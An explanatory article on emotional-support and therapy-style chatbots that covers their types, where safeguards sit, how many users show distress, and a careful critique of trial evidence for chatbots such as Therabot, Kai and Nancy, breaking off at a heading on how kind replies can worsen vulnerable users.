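# Emotional-support and therapy-style chatbots: handling distress, protecting vulnerable users and keeping safeguards intact

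## What emotional-support chatbots are and how people use them

An emotional-support chatbot is a conversational program that people use for comfort or for help with distress, whether or not its makers intended that use. Such programs date back to the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a research program that imitated a psychotherapist. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) cites ELIZA as an early attempt at a program that could pass for a human in conversation. Chatbots now run on almost any phone, and most people who confide in one seem to use a general-purpose assistant.

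### Three kinds of system

A purpose-built chatbot is one that its maker designed and offers for mental-health support. An early example is Woebot, which delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Newer ones, such as Therabot from Dartmouth College and Ash from the company Slingshot AI, generate their own sentences. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum standard for the newer type. The developer must train the underlying model further on mental-health concerns, add mental-health protections and test them before release, and reward the model during training for clinical appropriateness and health outcomes, not only for keeping users engaged or satisfied. Four of the five authors worked for Slingshot AI, so this is partly a seller's account of its own product, but it lists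 features a buyer can ask about.

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are made for any task, and some people choose to use them for emotional support. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", in a post that measured how people used it for those purposes.

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. The types of chatbot overlap, since anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot to act as a friend or therapist. OpenAI also lets users publish their own versions of ChatGPT in its GPT Store. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2024 analysis which found that the makers of many of these versions promoted them as emotional support.

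People who turn to chatbots for emotional support seem to use mostly general-purpose ones. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public in Belgium, all of whom had used a chatbot for this purpose. Among the students, 96% had used ChatGPT, as had 87% of the public. Replika and Character.AI were each under 3% in both groups. The researchers recruited through a course-credit scheme, LinkedIn, newspapers and lectures, which may have missed the people most attached to companion apps, but that probably doesn't account for such a wide gap. Part of the explanation is that people already have a general-purpose chatbot at hand. Nine in ten of the students used a free chatbot, and 29% said they used AI for mental health because they used it for everything.

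In January 2026, Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its purpose-built emotional-support chatbot, from the United Kingdom because it was unsure how British medical-device rules would apply. Stamatis and colleagues then asked former users where they had mainly gone for support. General-purpose AI was the most common answer, at 27%, while 26% had sought no support, 8% had gone to a private therapist and 5% to the National Health Service (NHS). Among the 157 who now used general-purpose AI for their mental health, 78% gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost, but fewer than one in five said it had felt more helpful than the alternatives. This suggests that heavy use alone is not proof of quality. Only 5.3% of the people invited replied, and they had used Ash more than those who did not reply, so the survey probably overstates how much users missed it.

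### Scripted and generative replies

The 2017 version of Woebot followed a script. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes it as a decision tree, in which the user's answer to each prepared message determines the next one. Woebot began a conversation by asking what was going on in the user's life and what their mood was. Users could pick a suggested answer or type their own, and at certain points language-processing software matched the typed answer to one of the available branches. Someone who reported loneliness received a prepared line of sympathy, and someone who reported anxiety got an offer of help with the event behind it. Participants who indicated suicidality, self-harm or long-standing depression automatically received helpline numbers. The tree stayed the same for everyone throughout the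 study, a small two-week trial in which depression scores fell further with Woebot than with an ebook.

With this design, developers can read every sentence the program can produce before any user sees it, so it cannot give a dangerous instruction that nobody wrote. But if a person describes despair in words that the sorting software was not prepared for, the conversation goes down the wrong branch and an otherwise harmless sentence arrives at the wrong moment. Woebot's introduction warned users of this, comparing the program to a "choose your own adventure self-help book". Retrieval-based chatbots are slightly more flexible. Tieu and colleagues explain that these systems use the user's message and its context to pick the best match from a set of prepared replies. People still control the wording, but the system may choose the wrong reply.

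A large language model generates its replies instead of selecting them from a prewritten set. Its developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and then train it further on examples and ratings until it behaves like an assistant. To produce a reply, the system gives the model the conversation so far and any standing instructions. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A generative chatbot can therefore respond sensibly to situations that nobody anticipated. The randomness also means that the same message can get different replies at different times, and because the model processes the conversation so far, earlier messages can change how it answers the latest one.

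No one can review every possible output of a generative chatbot. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* that, because these networks are opaque and their output is partly random, there can be no theoretical guarantee of what a model will or will not do. Developers can only test a model and estimate how often it fails. If 1,000 independent test conversations produce no harmful reply, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate at anywhere up to about 3 in 1,000, which could mean 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Only a scripted chatbot can therefore be guaranteed to use safe wording, but it will often miss the user's point, which a generative one usually gets. Developers can combine the two, for instance by showing a fixed, clinician-written message whenever a generative chatbot encounters a crisis.

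### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful replies or bring help to the user. The most fundamental safeguards are built into the model through training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced an update for which the company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are good or bad, and used them to train and check the model. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies.

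The operator's instructions come next. An operator is a company that builds a product on a model, often one made by another firm. It writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. These can set a role, exclude topics or specify what to do when a user mentions suicide. The operator can rewrite them in an afternoon. But like any other text the model receives, they only shift the probabilities of what it writes, so the model is likely to follow them but not certain to.

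A classifier is a separate model that scans messages for signs of risk and triggers an action, such as displaying a helpline or alerting a person. If it detects the risk, it can trigger the action even when the chatbot's own reply goes wrong. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models, which requires some detection of this kind.

A chatbot's interface can also include safeguards. ChatGPT has reminders to take a break in long sessions, easier access to crisis hotlines and, since September 2025, parental controls that can notify a parent about a teenager's use. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar notices.

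Human staff are another safeguard, and the scarcest. In the Woebot trial, a psychologist monitored the conversations, though not in real time, and the program told users so. Monitoring is harder for general-purpose chatbots because of the volume of messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages that reach them.

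A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can write the instructions, add a classifier, design the interface and hire reviewers, but it usually has little influence over how the developer trained the model.

### Clinical terms and questionnaires

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passing wish not to wake up to a worked-out plan. A plan means the person has thought about how, when or where, and intent means they expect to act. Clinicians ask about each separately because many people have suicidal thoughts for years without a plan or intent, and the danger is more immediate once both are present. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It calls for a different conversation, although the same person may also have suicidal thoughts.

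Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the thinking a chatbot is likely to encounter: the person finds personal meaning in neutral events, infers threat or hidden intent, and settles on one interpretation when the evidence is unclear. Mania is a state of elevated mood, energy and confidence in which a person needs little sleep and makes plans with poor judgement. A manic user may sound delighted, so a system that screens only for sadness will miss the emergency.

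Trials of chatbots mostly measure symptoms with two short questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, has nine questions about depression over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. By the usual cut-offs, 5 marks mild depression, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe and 20 severe. The ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, so someone with a low total may still have given an alarming answer. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale, or GAD-7, has seven questions scored in the same way, for a total of 0 to 21, with cut-offs at 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Both are screening tools, not diagnoses, but the scores can show that a product's users are more unwell than assumed. Fitzpatrick and colleagues described their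 student volunteers as a nonclinical population, yet 46% of them began the trial with moderately severe or severe depression scores.

### How many people, and how sure the numbers are

The most cited figures on distress among chatbot users are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT. In a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used the figure of 800 million weekly users at the time. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).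 The last column below assumes that the 2025 rates still hold, which they may not.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

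Adding the rows together would double-count users who show more than one sign. The rows also don't give a yearly total, because some people will appear week after week and others only once. The number affected over a year must be at least as large as the number in any single week.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of a rare event. Any detector of rare events trades recall, the share of true cases it catches, against precision, the share of its alarms that are true. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are truly at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, it raises about 6,300 alarms, of which only 1,350 are right, and a naive count would put the rate at 0.63%, about four times the true figure. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the naive count falls to 0.23%.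 OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall and that its estimates may change materially, but its announcement gives neither precision nor recall. The suicide figure for users may also miss people at risk, because it includes only explicit signs of planning or intent and so leaves out people who only hint, people with ideation and no plan, and anyone who keeps quiet. It is safest to treat the figure as an order of magnitude, around a million people a week on one product.

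Surveys have measured how many people turn to chatbots for support. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). At almost the same time, the health-research organisation KFF polled 1,343 adults (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026) and found that 16% had sought mental-health information from AI in the past year (KFF, 2026). A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked chatbots for mental-health advice, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026).

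Other figures are much higher. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* collects survey estimates of 24% of adults in the United States, 28% of community members in Australia and 37% of adults in the United Kingdom. Much of the spread comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted. In a survey of 499 Americans who said they had a mental-health condition, recruited online without random sampling, the figure was 48.7%. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports nearly a third, but only among adults who already use generative AI, rising to almost half of those in severe distress. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports just under 3% of adolescents surveyed in England, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Different ages and question wording may explain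 some of the gap from the American figure, but probably not all of it. For American adults, 10 to 16% is the best-supported range because it comes from national samples rather than volunteers.

Emotional conversations are still a small share of chatbot use. Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Bernaerts and colleagues, analysed about a million ChatGPT conversations and found relationships and personal reflection in 1.9% of them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of conversations are requests for personal guidance, including guidance on careers and money. These shares are compatible with the surveys because most people who confide in a chatbot do so only occasionally. Of the Belgian students, 68% did so rarely and none did so daily. A developer who tests a general-purpose chatbot on a random sample of its conversations will therefore see very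 few in which people seek emotional support.

### Why people turn to a chatbot

Mental-health care is scarce and often expensive. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 1.8 million people are on NHS waiting lists for mental-health services. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

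A shortage of professional care only partly explains why people use these chatbots. Among the Belgian students, 63% cited constant availability, 47% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person and 33% valued anonymity, while only 19% mentioned that it was free or cheaper than professional help. More than half had been in treatment or still were. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people with suicidal ideation or other mental-health concerns, found a similar pattern in a group at much higher risk. Most respondents had professional care, and protecting themselves and their relationships mattered more to them than lack of access. One participant, who was in therapy at the time, used AI to get through panic attacks so as not to burden others.

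Many users keep the conversations secret out of the same wish for privacy. Of the 42 Belgian students with experience of therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot, and nearly two-thirds of the young Americans in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study had told no one. When one of these users reaches a crisis, their clinician, parents and friends may all be unaware of the conversation.

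## Judging whether a chatbot relieves depression and anxiety

People who feel better after a month of talking to a chatbot might have felt better without it. Depression and anxiety often ease with time, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so they are likely to improve whatever they do. To separate a chatbot's effect from this improvement, researchers run randomised controlled trials, which assign volunteers by chance to either the chatbot or a control group. The groups start out similar apart from chance differences, so if their symptoms later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference probably comes from what each group received.

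### Reading a trial

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size. They divide the difference between the chatbot and control groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. This gives Cohen's d or, with a correction for small samples, Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.5, the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 69% of the control group.

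A single trial only estimates a chatbot's effect. The 95% confidence interval around that estimate is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. The interval narrows as the number of participants grows. If it includes zero, the trial has not ruled out that the chatbot has no effect.

A reader also needs to know who enrolled and whom the researchers turned away, since a result from mildly distressed students may not hold for patients with severe depression. The control group's treatment matters just as much. People on a waiting list get nothing until the trial ends, so the chatbot's measured effect includes any benefit from having something to do and expecting it to work. A trial of a few weeks cannot show whether the benefit lasts a year. Dropouts can distort the result if the people who leave are the ones the chatbot failed to help. Researchers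 usually guard against this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. Many trials are run by people who built or sell the product, and they choose the comparison and the outcomes.

Participants nearly always know whether they have been using a chatbot, and they rate their own symptoms, so hope alone can lower their scores. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 0.28 for the placebo effect of digital treatments. That is about as large as some of the effects researchers report when they compare chatbots with no treatment.

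### Therabot and the 51% figure

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes the 2025 trial of Therabot, which Dartmouth College developed and funded. The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Participants reported their own symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), although Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* calls them diagnosed patients.

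Chance put 106 people in the Therabot group and 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day, and for another four they could continue without prompts. They spent about six hours with it on average. Only seven people withdrew, so dropouts are not a serious worry here. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, gives the average fall in depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9:

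| Time since the start | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

Dartmouth's announcement led with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That figure compares Therabot users' symptoms with their own at the start. If it refers to the 7.93-point fall at eight weeks, their average starting score was about 15.5. From a similar starting score, the fall in the waiting-list group comes to about 27%. More than half of the improvement among Therabot users would therefore probably have happened without it, and Therabot added a reduction of about 24% of the starting score.

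An extra 3.5 points is still a worthwhile benefit. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6 points, gives an effect size of nearly 0.6, although published figures can differ because analysts choose different standard deviations and make adjustments. For anxiety, the reported effect size at four weeks was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.30, so the true effect could be anything from modest to very large. About 27% of participants were already in some form of treatment. Random assignment spread them across both groups, so this is unlikely to explain the difference, but it means the trial partly tested Therabot as an addition to other care.

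The Therabot trial had no therapy group. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but he was comparing the fall in symptoms among Therabot's users with falls in other studies. Both falls include any improvement that would have happened over time without treatment. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to have an active control group, which would receive another treatment.

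The pilot study of Ash by Hull and colleagues, two of whom worked for its maker, had no control group. Its effect of 0.93 for depression measures change from the users' own starting scores, so it can't be compared with the smaller effect from Therabot's randomised trial. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and kept 305. To be eligible, users had to complete at least one later questionnaire, which excluded anyone who gave up immediately. Of those 305, 48% fell into a group the researchers labelled non-responders.

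### Kai against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reports a trial that divided 995 distressed university students in Israel into three groups. One group used Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps, for 12 weeks. Another attended face-to-face group therapy for 12 weeks, and the third was put on a waiting list. On the GAD-7, a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users ended 2.17 points lower than the therapy group (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list. Their depression scores were 1.99 points lower than the waiting list's, but Kai had no clear advantage over group therapy for depression. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder did not differ between any of the groups.

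The two anxiety figures are almost identical, which means that group therapy did no better than waiting. Kai therefore outperformed a treatment that did not reduce anxiety in this trial, so the result is not evidence that it matches therapy that works. One possible reason for the poor result from group therapy is that each group had 20 participants and met for 90 minutes a week, or four and a half minutes per person, according to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025). In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani, the lead author, suggests that a weekly meeting may have been too little because the trial took place during a long period of national stress. The registry entry also describes a second experiment comparing Kai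 with individual counselling, which would be a much harder test.

Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users dropped below the cut-off, against 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. The trial enrolled students with mild to moderate distress, so many of them probably began just above the cut-off, where a small improvement is enough to cross it. That would make these percentages look far more dramatic than a difference of two points.

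ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that three months after treatment, the chatbot's advantage over the waiting list was still 2.08 points for anxiety and 1.79 for depression. By then, about 35% of each group had been lost to follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Equal losses are less worrying than unequal ones, but people may have left the groups for different reasons.

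Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. The registry lists the trial as self-funded and does not mark it as registered in advance. The entry is dated 12 May 2025, but the trial began on 1 April, according to the published abstract. The registry also lists substance use as a primary outcome, but the abstract does not. None of this shows that the results are wrong. But registering a trial before it starts prevents researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, and that protection is weaker here than it should be.

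### What a comparison with ChatGPT adds

A trial that compares a purpose-built chatbot with a waiting list can show that using the chatbot is better than waiting, but not which part of the experience helped. Comparing it with ChatGPT can narrow this down, because people who talk to ChatGPT about their problems also put their worries into words, get a patient reply at any hour and expect the technology to do some good. If users of the purpose-built chatbot improve more than ChatGPT users, the extra benefit probably comes from something specific to it, such as its therapeutic method or training. If they don't, a buyer has little reason to pay for it on grounds of effectiveness, although it may still be safer. The comparison also matches the choice most users face, since they already have a general-purpose chatbot on their phone. But the results would also be equal if neither chatbot worked,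 so the trial still needs an untreated group.

In a three-week trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked 44 adults to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small step that would improve their situation. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapist, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, both chatbots reduced depression more than questionnaires alone, with effects of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

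ChatMind could still be noticeably better or worse than ChatGPT. The researchers planned a pilot that could detect only very large effects, and with groups of 44 and 60, a rough calculation puts the margin of error at about 0.4 either way. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users, and more of them dropped out. The researchers relied on an intention-to-treat analysis because comparing only those who finished would have set ChatMind's most persistent users against a broader group. They recruited some participants through another app from ChatMind's parent company. ChatGPT was running mainly on GPT-4o at the time, so the result may not hold for later models.

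A larger trial with four groups favoured the purpose-built chatbot. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults to Nancy (which uses a language model specialised for counselling), ChatGPT, a self-help e-book or a waiting list. After 28 days, PHQ-9 scores had fallen 2.13 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 3.66), 2.95 points more than on the waiting list and 5.81 points more than with the e-book.

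Subtracting these figures from one another shows that ChatGPT's users did only about 0.8 of a point better than people who waited, and readers of the e-book did nearly three points worse. It is hard to see why a self-help book would be so much worse than nothing. Uneven dropout or chance may have distorted the e-book group's scores, and if so, it could have affected the other groups too. Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT is the best evidence so far that specialised training adds something, but it needs to be confirmed in a second trial.

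### Skill in a session and the bond with the user

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested how well chatbots conduct therapy with and without software from the company Limbic that guides their clinical reasoning. In the study, 227 people each had live sessions with a general-purpose model, the same kind of model with Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts on a standard scale of CBT competence, without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. Limbic reports that models with its software scored 43% higher than models without it, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

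The blind rating is a strength because the clinicians could not deliberately favour their own profession or the sponsor. But they were rating technique, and a well-conducted session does not guarantee that the patient recovers. Limbic has only observational data on recovery. In its analysis of 8,920 users, 52% of those with the most exposure to the software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Users were not randomly assigned to a level of exposure. Those who worked through more structured sessions may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with, and some were also seeing an NHS therapist at the time. Any of these factors could explain part or all of the gap.

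Many trials also measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the trust and sense of shared purpose between a patient and a therapist. The usual questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, covers the bond and agreement on goals and tasks. Therabot's users gave it an average of 3.59 out of 5, which Heinz and colleagues considered similar to outpatient psychotherapy, and Ash's users gave it 3.96 after six weeks. But *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a score of 3.64 for Wysa, an earlier chatbot, within five days of people installing it. Woebot's own staff had argued even earlier, in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021), that users form a human-level bond with their chatbot. Because people reached similar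 scores within days using much older technology, the questionnaire probably measures something other than what develops between a patient and a therapist over months.

It is also unclear how far the bond causes improvement. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more, with a coefficient of 0.31 (0 would mean no association). The published abstract gives −0.58 as the link between alliance and symptoms, where a negative number means fewer symptoms. ReachMD instead gives −0.58 as the link between use and symptoms, and −0.18 as the indirect link from alliance through use to symptoms. ReachMD's version fits the arithmetic, since 0.31 times −0.58 is about −0.18. If it is right, the bond seems to have helped by keeping students engaged, but this indirect link is much weaker than the abstract's figure. Even this link is only an association, since students may have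 warmed to Kai because they were already recovering. In the trial by Zhu and colleagues, people rated Nancy and ChatGPT as about equally empathetic, yet symptoms fell further with Nancy.

### Pooled results and the next chatbot

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials and gives the more precise ones more weight. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots with 6,314 participants. The average effect was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. An effect of this size means the average chatbot user was better off than about 62% of the control group, but the low end of the interval is close to zero, so the trials only just establish an average benefit.

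That confidence interval describes the average effect of all such chatbots. A prediction interval is more useful to somebody deciding whether to build or buy a particular one, because it estimates the range in which the true effect would fall in 95% of new trials similar to those in the analysis. More trials can make the confidence interval very narrow, but the prediction interval stays wide if chatbots really do differ in their effects. Zhang and colleagues reported a prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 6 points on the PHQ-9, as in the Therabot trial, users of a new chatbot could end up anywhere from 5 points worse than the control group to 10 points better.

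If the true effects follow a bell curve, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. With an average effect of 0.30, a new chatbot then has roughly a 30% chance of doing worse than what it is compared with, and a little over a one-in-three chance of an effect above 0.5. These figures are approximate, partly because the published interval is centred on 0.41 instead of 0.30, for no obvious reason. Using 0.41 as the average would lower the chance of doing worse to about one in four. Either way, the risk is large enough that a developer can't cite the average effect as proof that a new product works.

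A negative effect does not necessarily mean that a chatbot harms people, because some control groups also received useful help. One trial, for example, compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for parents in Hong Kong. The 14 trials also had very different aims. One gave patients information from ChatGPT before knee surgery, and another took place in an English-speaking course. These differences explain part of the spread in results, so the interval may be too wide for someone whose chatbot closely resembles one that has already done well.

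Other reviews selected or grouped studies differently. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 trials, all of CBT chatbots for adults who already had symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers ten trials of CBT chatbots and excludes pilots. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies and separates scripted from generative systems. Positive numbers in the table favour the chatbot, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

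| Review | Chatbots | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | CBT, any technology | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | CBT, mostly retrieval-based | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Du and colleagues | Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues | Based on large language models | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

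For depression, Gong and colleagues give a prediction interval from −0.13 to 1.23. By the same reasoning as before, the next CBT chatbot has only about a one-in-twenty chance of doing worse than its comparison. This is much more encouraging than the result for generative chatbots in general, and suggests that an established therapeutic method makes a chatbot's results more predictable. But the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, mainly because many trials had a high risk of bias and their results varied widely. The effect on depression also shrank to 0.32 at follow-up.

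Yuan and colleagues found a benefit for depression and essentially none for anxiety. Their confidence interval for anxiety is narrow enough to exclude even an average effect of 0.2. Although the review appeared in November 2026, eight of its ten trials used retrieval-based chatbots, including the 2017 version of Woebot. A fresh search in August 2026 found no more eligible trials. The anxiety result therefore mostly reflects older technology and doesn't contradict the improvements in anxiety with Therabot and Kai. The pooled trials also don't establish whether generative chatbots work better than scripted ones. In the review by Du and colleagues, generative systems had higher average effects, but the intervals are wide enough to include a large negative effect.

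### People the trials leave out

The Kai trial excluded students with active suicidal ideation, anyone in a psychiatric crisis and anyone diagnosed with psychosis or bipolar disorder. The Ash pilot excluded people whose answers to a suicide-risk questionnaire called for immediate referral, so even its audit of the chatbot's safety measures covered only lower-risk users. Du and colleagues excluded people at risk of suicide from their review. Researchers have good ethical reasons for these exclusions, but the trials therefore contain hardly any observations of how a chatbot handles the people it could harm most.

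The Therabot trial tested the chatbot together with staff who monitored it closely. They checked its replies after it sent them and contacted participants when something went wrong. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal ideation and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. With 106 users, that is about one safety intervention for every seven people. At the same rate, a million users would need more than 140,000. Nobody knows what would have happened in those 15 cases without the staff. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

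The trials are also too small to rule out rare but serious harms. ReachMD reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, but with none among 336 users, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, and the researchers had screened these users for risk. Individual users can also be harmed even when the average improves. In the Ash pilot, depression scores fell substantially overall, but 5 of the 218 people with six-week results had got worse.

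### The argument for wider use

Supporters of wider use point to the shortage of care. In Dartmouth's announcement, Jacobson said that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, a waiting list is the right comparison, and an extra 3.5 points of relief is a realistic estimate of the benefit they are missing. Even a small effect adds up if a chatbot can reach millions of people cheaply.

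Shoshani argues that therapy, which comes once a week or after months of waiting, isn't available when someone panics at midnight or before an exam. She told HCPLive that chatbots could support people before treatment, between sessions and after treatment ends, and should get those at higher risk to a clinician faster. Neither she nor Jacobson wants chatbots to replace therapists.

This is a good argument when applied to adults with mild or moderate symptoms who resemble the people in the trials. How much they gain depends on what they would have done otherwise. Dolan reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted in the ISRCTN entry. That may be harmless for a student whose anxiety has passed, but a student with PTSD, which Kai did not relieve, could miss out on treatment that works. Others would have used ChatGPT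 instead, and the two trials that included it had conflicting results on whether a purpose-built chatbot is better.

The safeguards used in these trials would also be hard to keep while reaching millions of people cheaply. Researchers screened participants before enrolling them, and Therabot had staff ready to intervene. A company that drops both safeguards to reach more people can no longer cite the trials as evidence that its product is safe.

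## Working out which users can be harmed, and how

Because the trials excluded most of the people whom a chatbot could harm, evidence about them has to come from simulated conversations, chat logs and court filings. Much of it concerns replies that sound kind, such as reassurance, encouragement and agreement. These replies help most people who are upset, but in someone with a particular condition they can strengthen the habit of thought that keeps the person ill. Because they also bring relief, the person seeks more of them. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, or VAIL. Each message in the loop can look harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one reply at a time is likely to miss it.

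### How a kind reply can make someone worse

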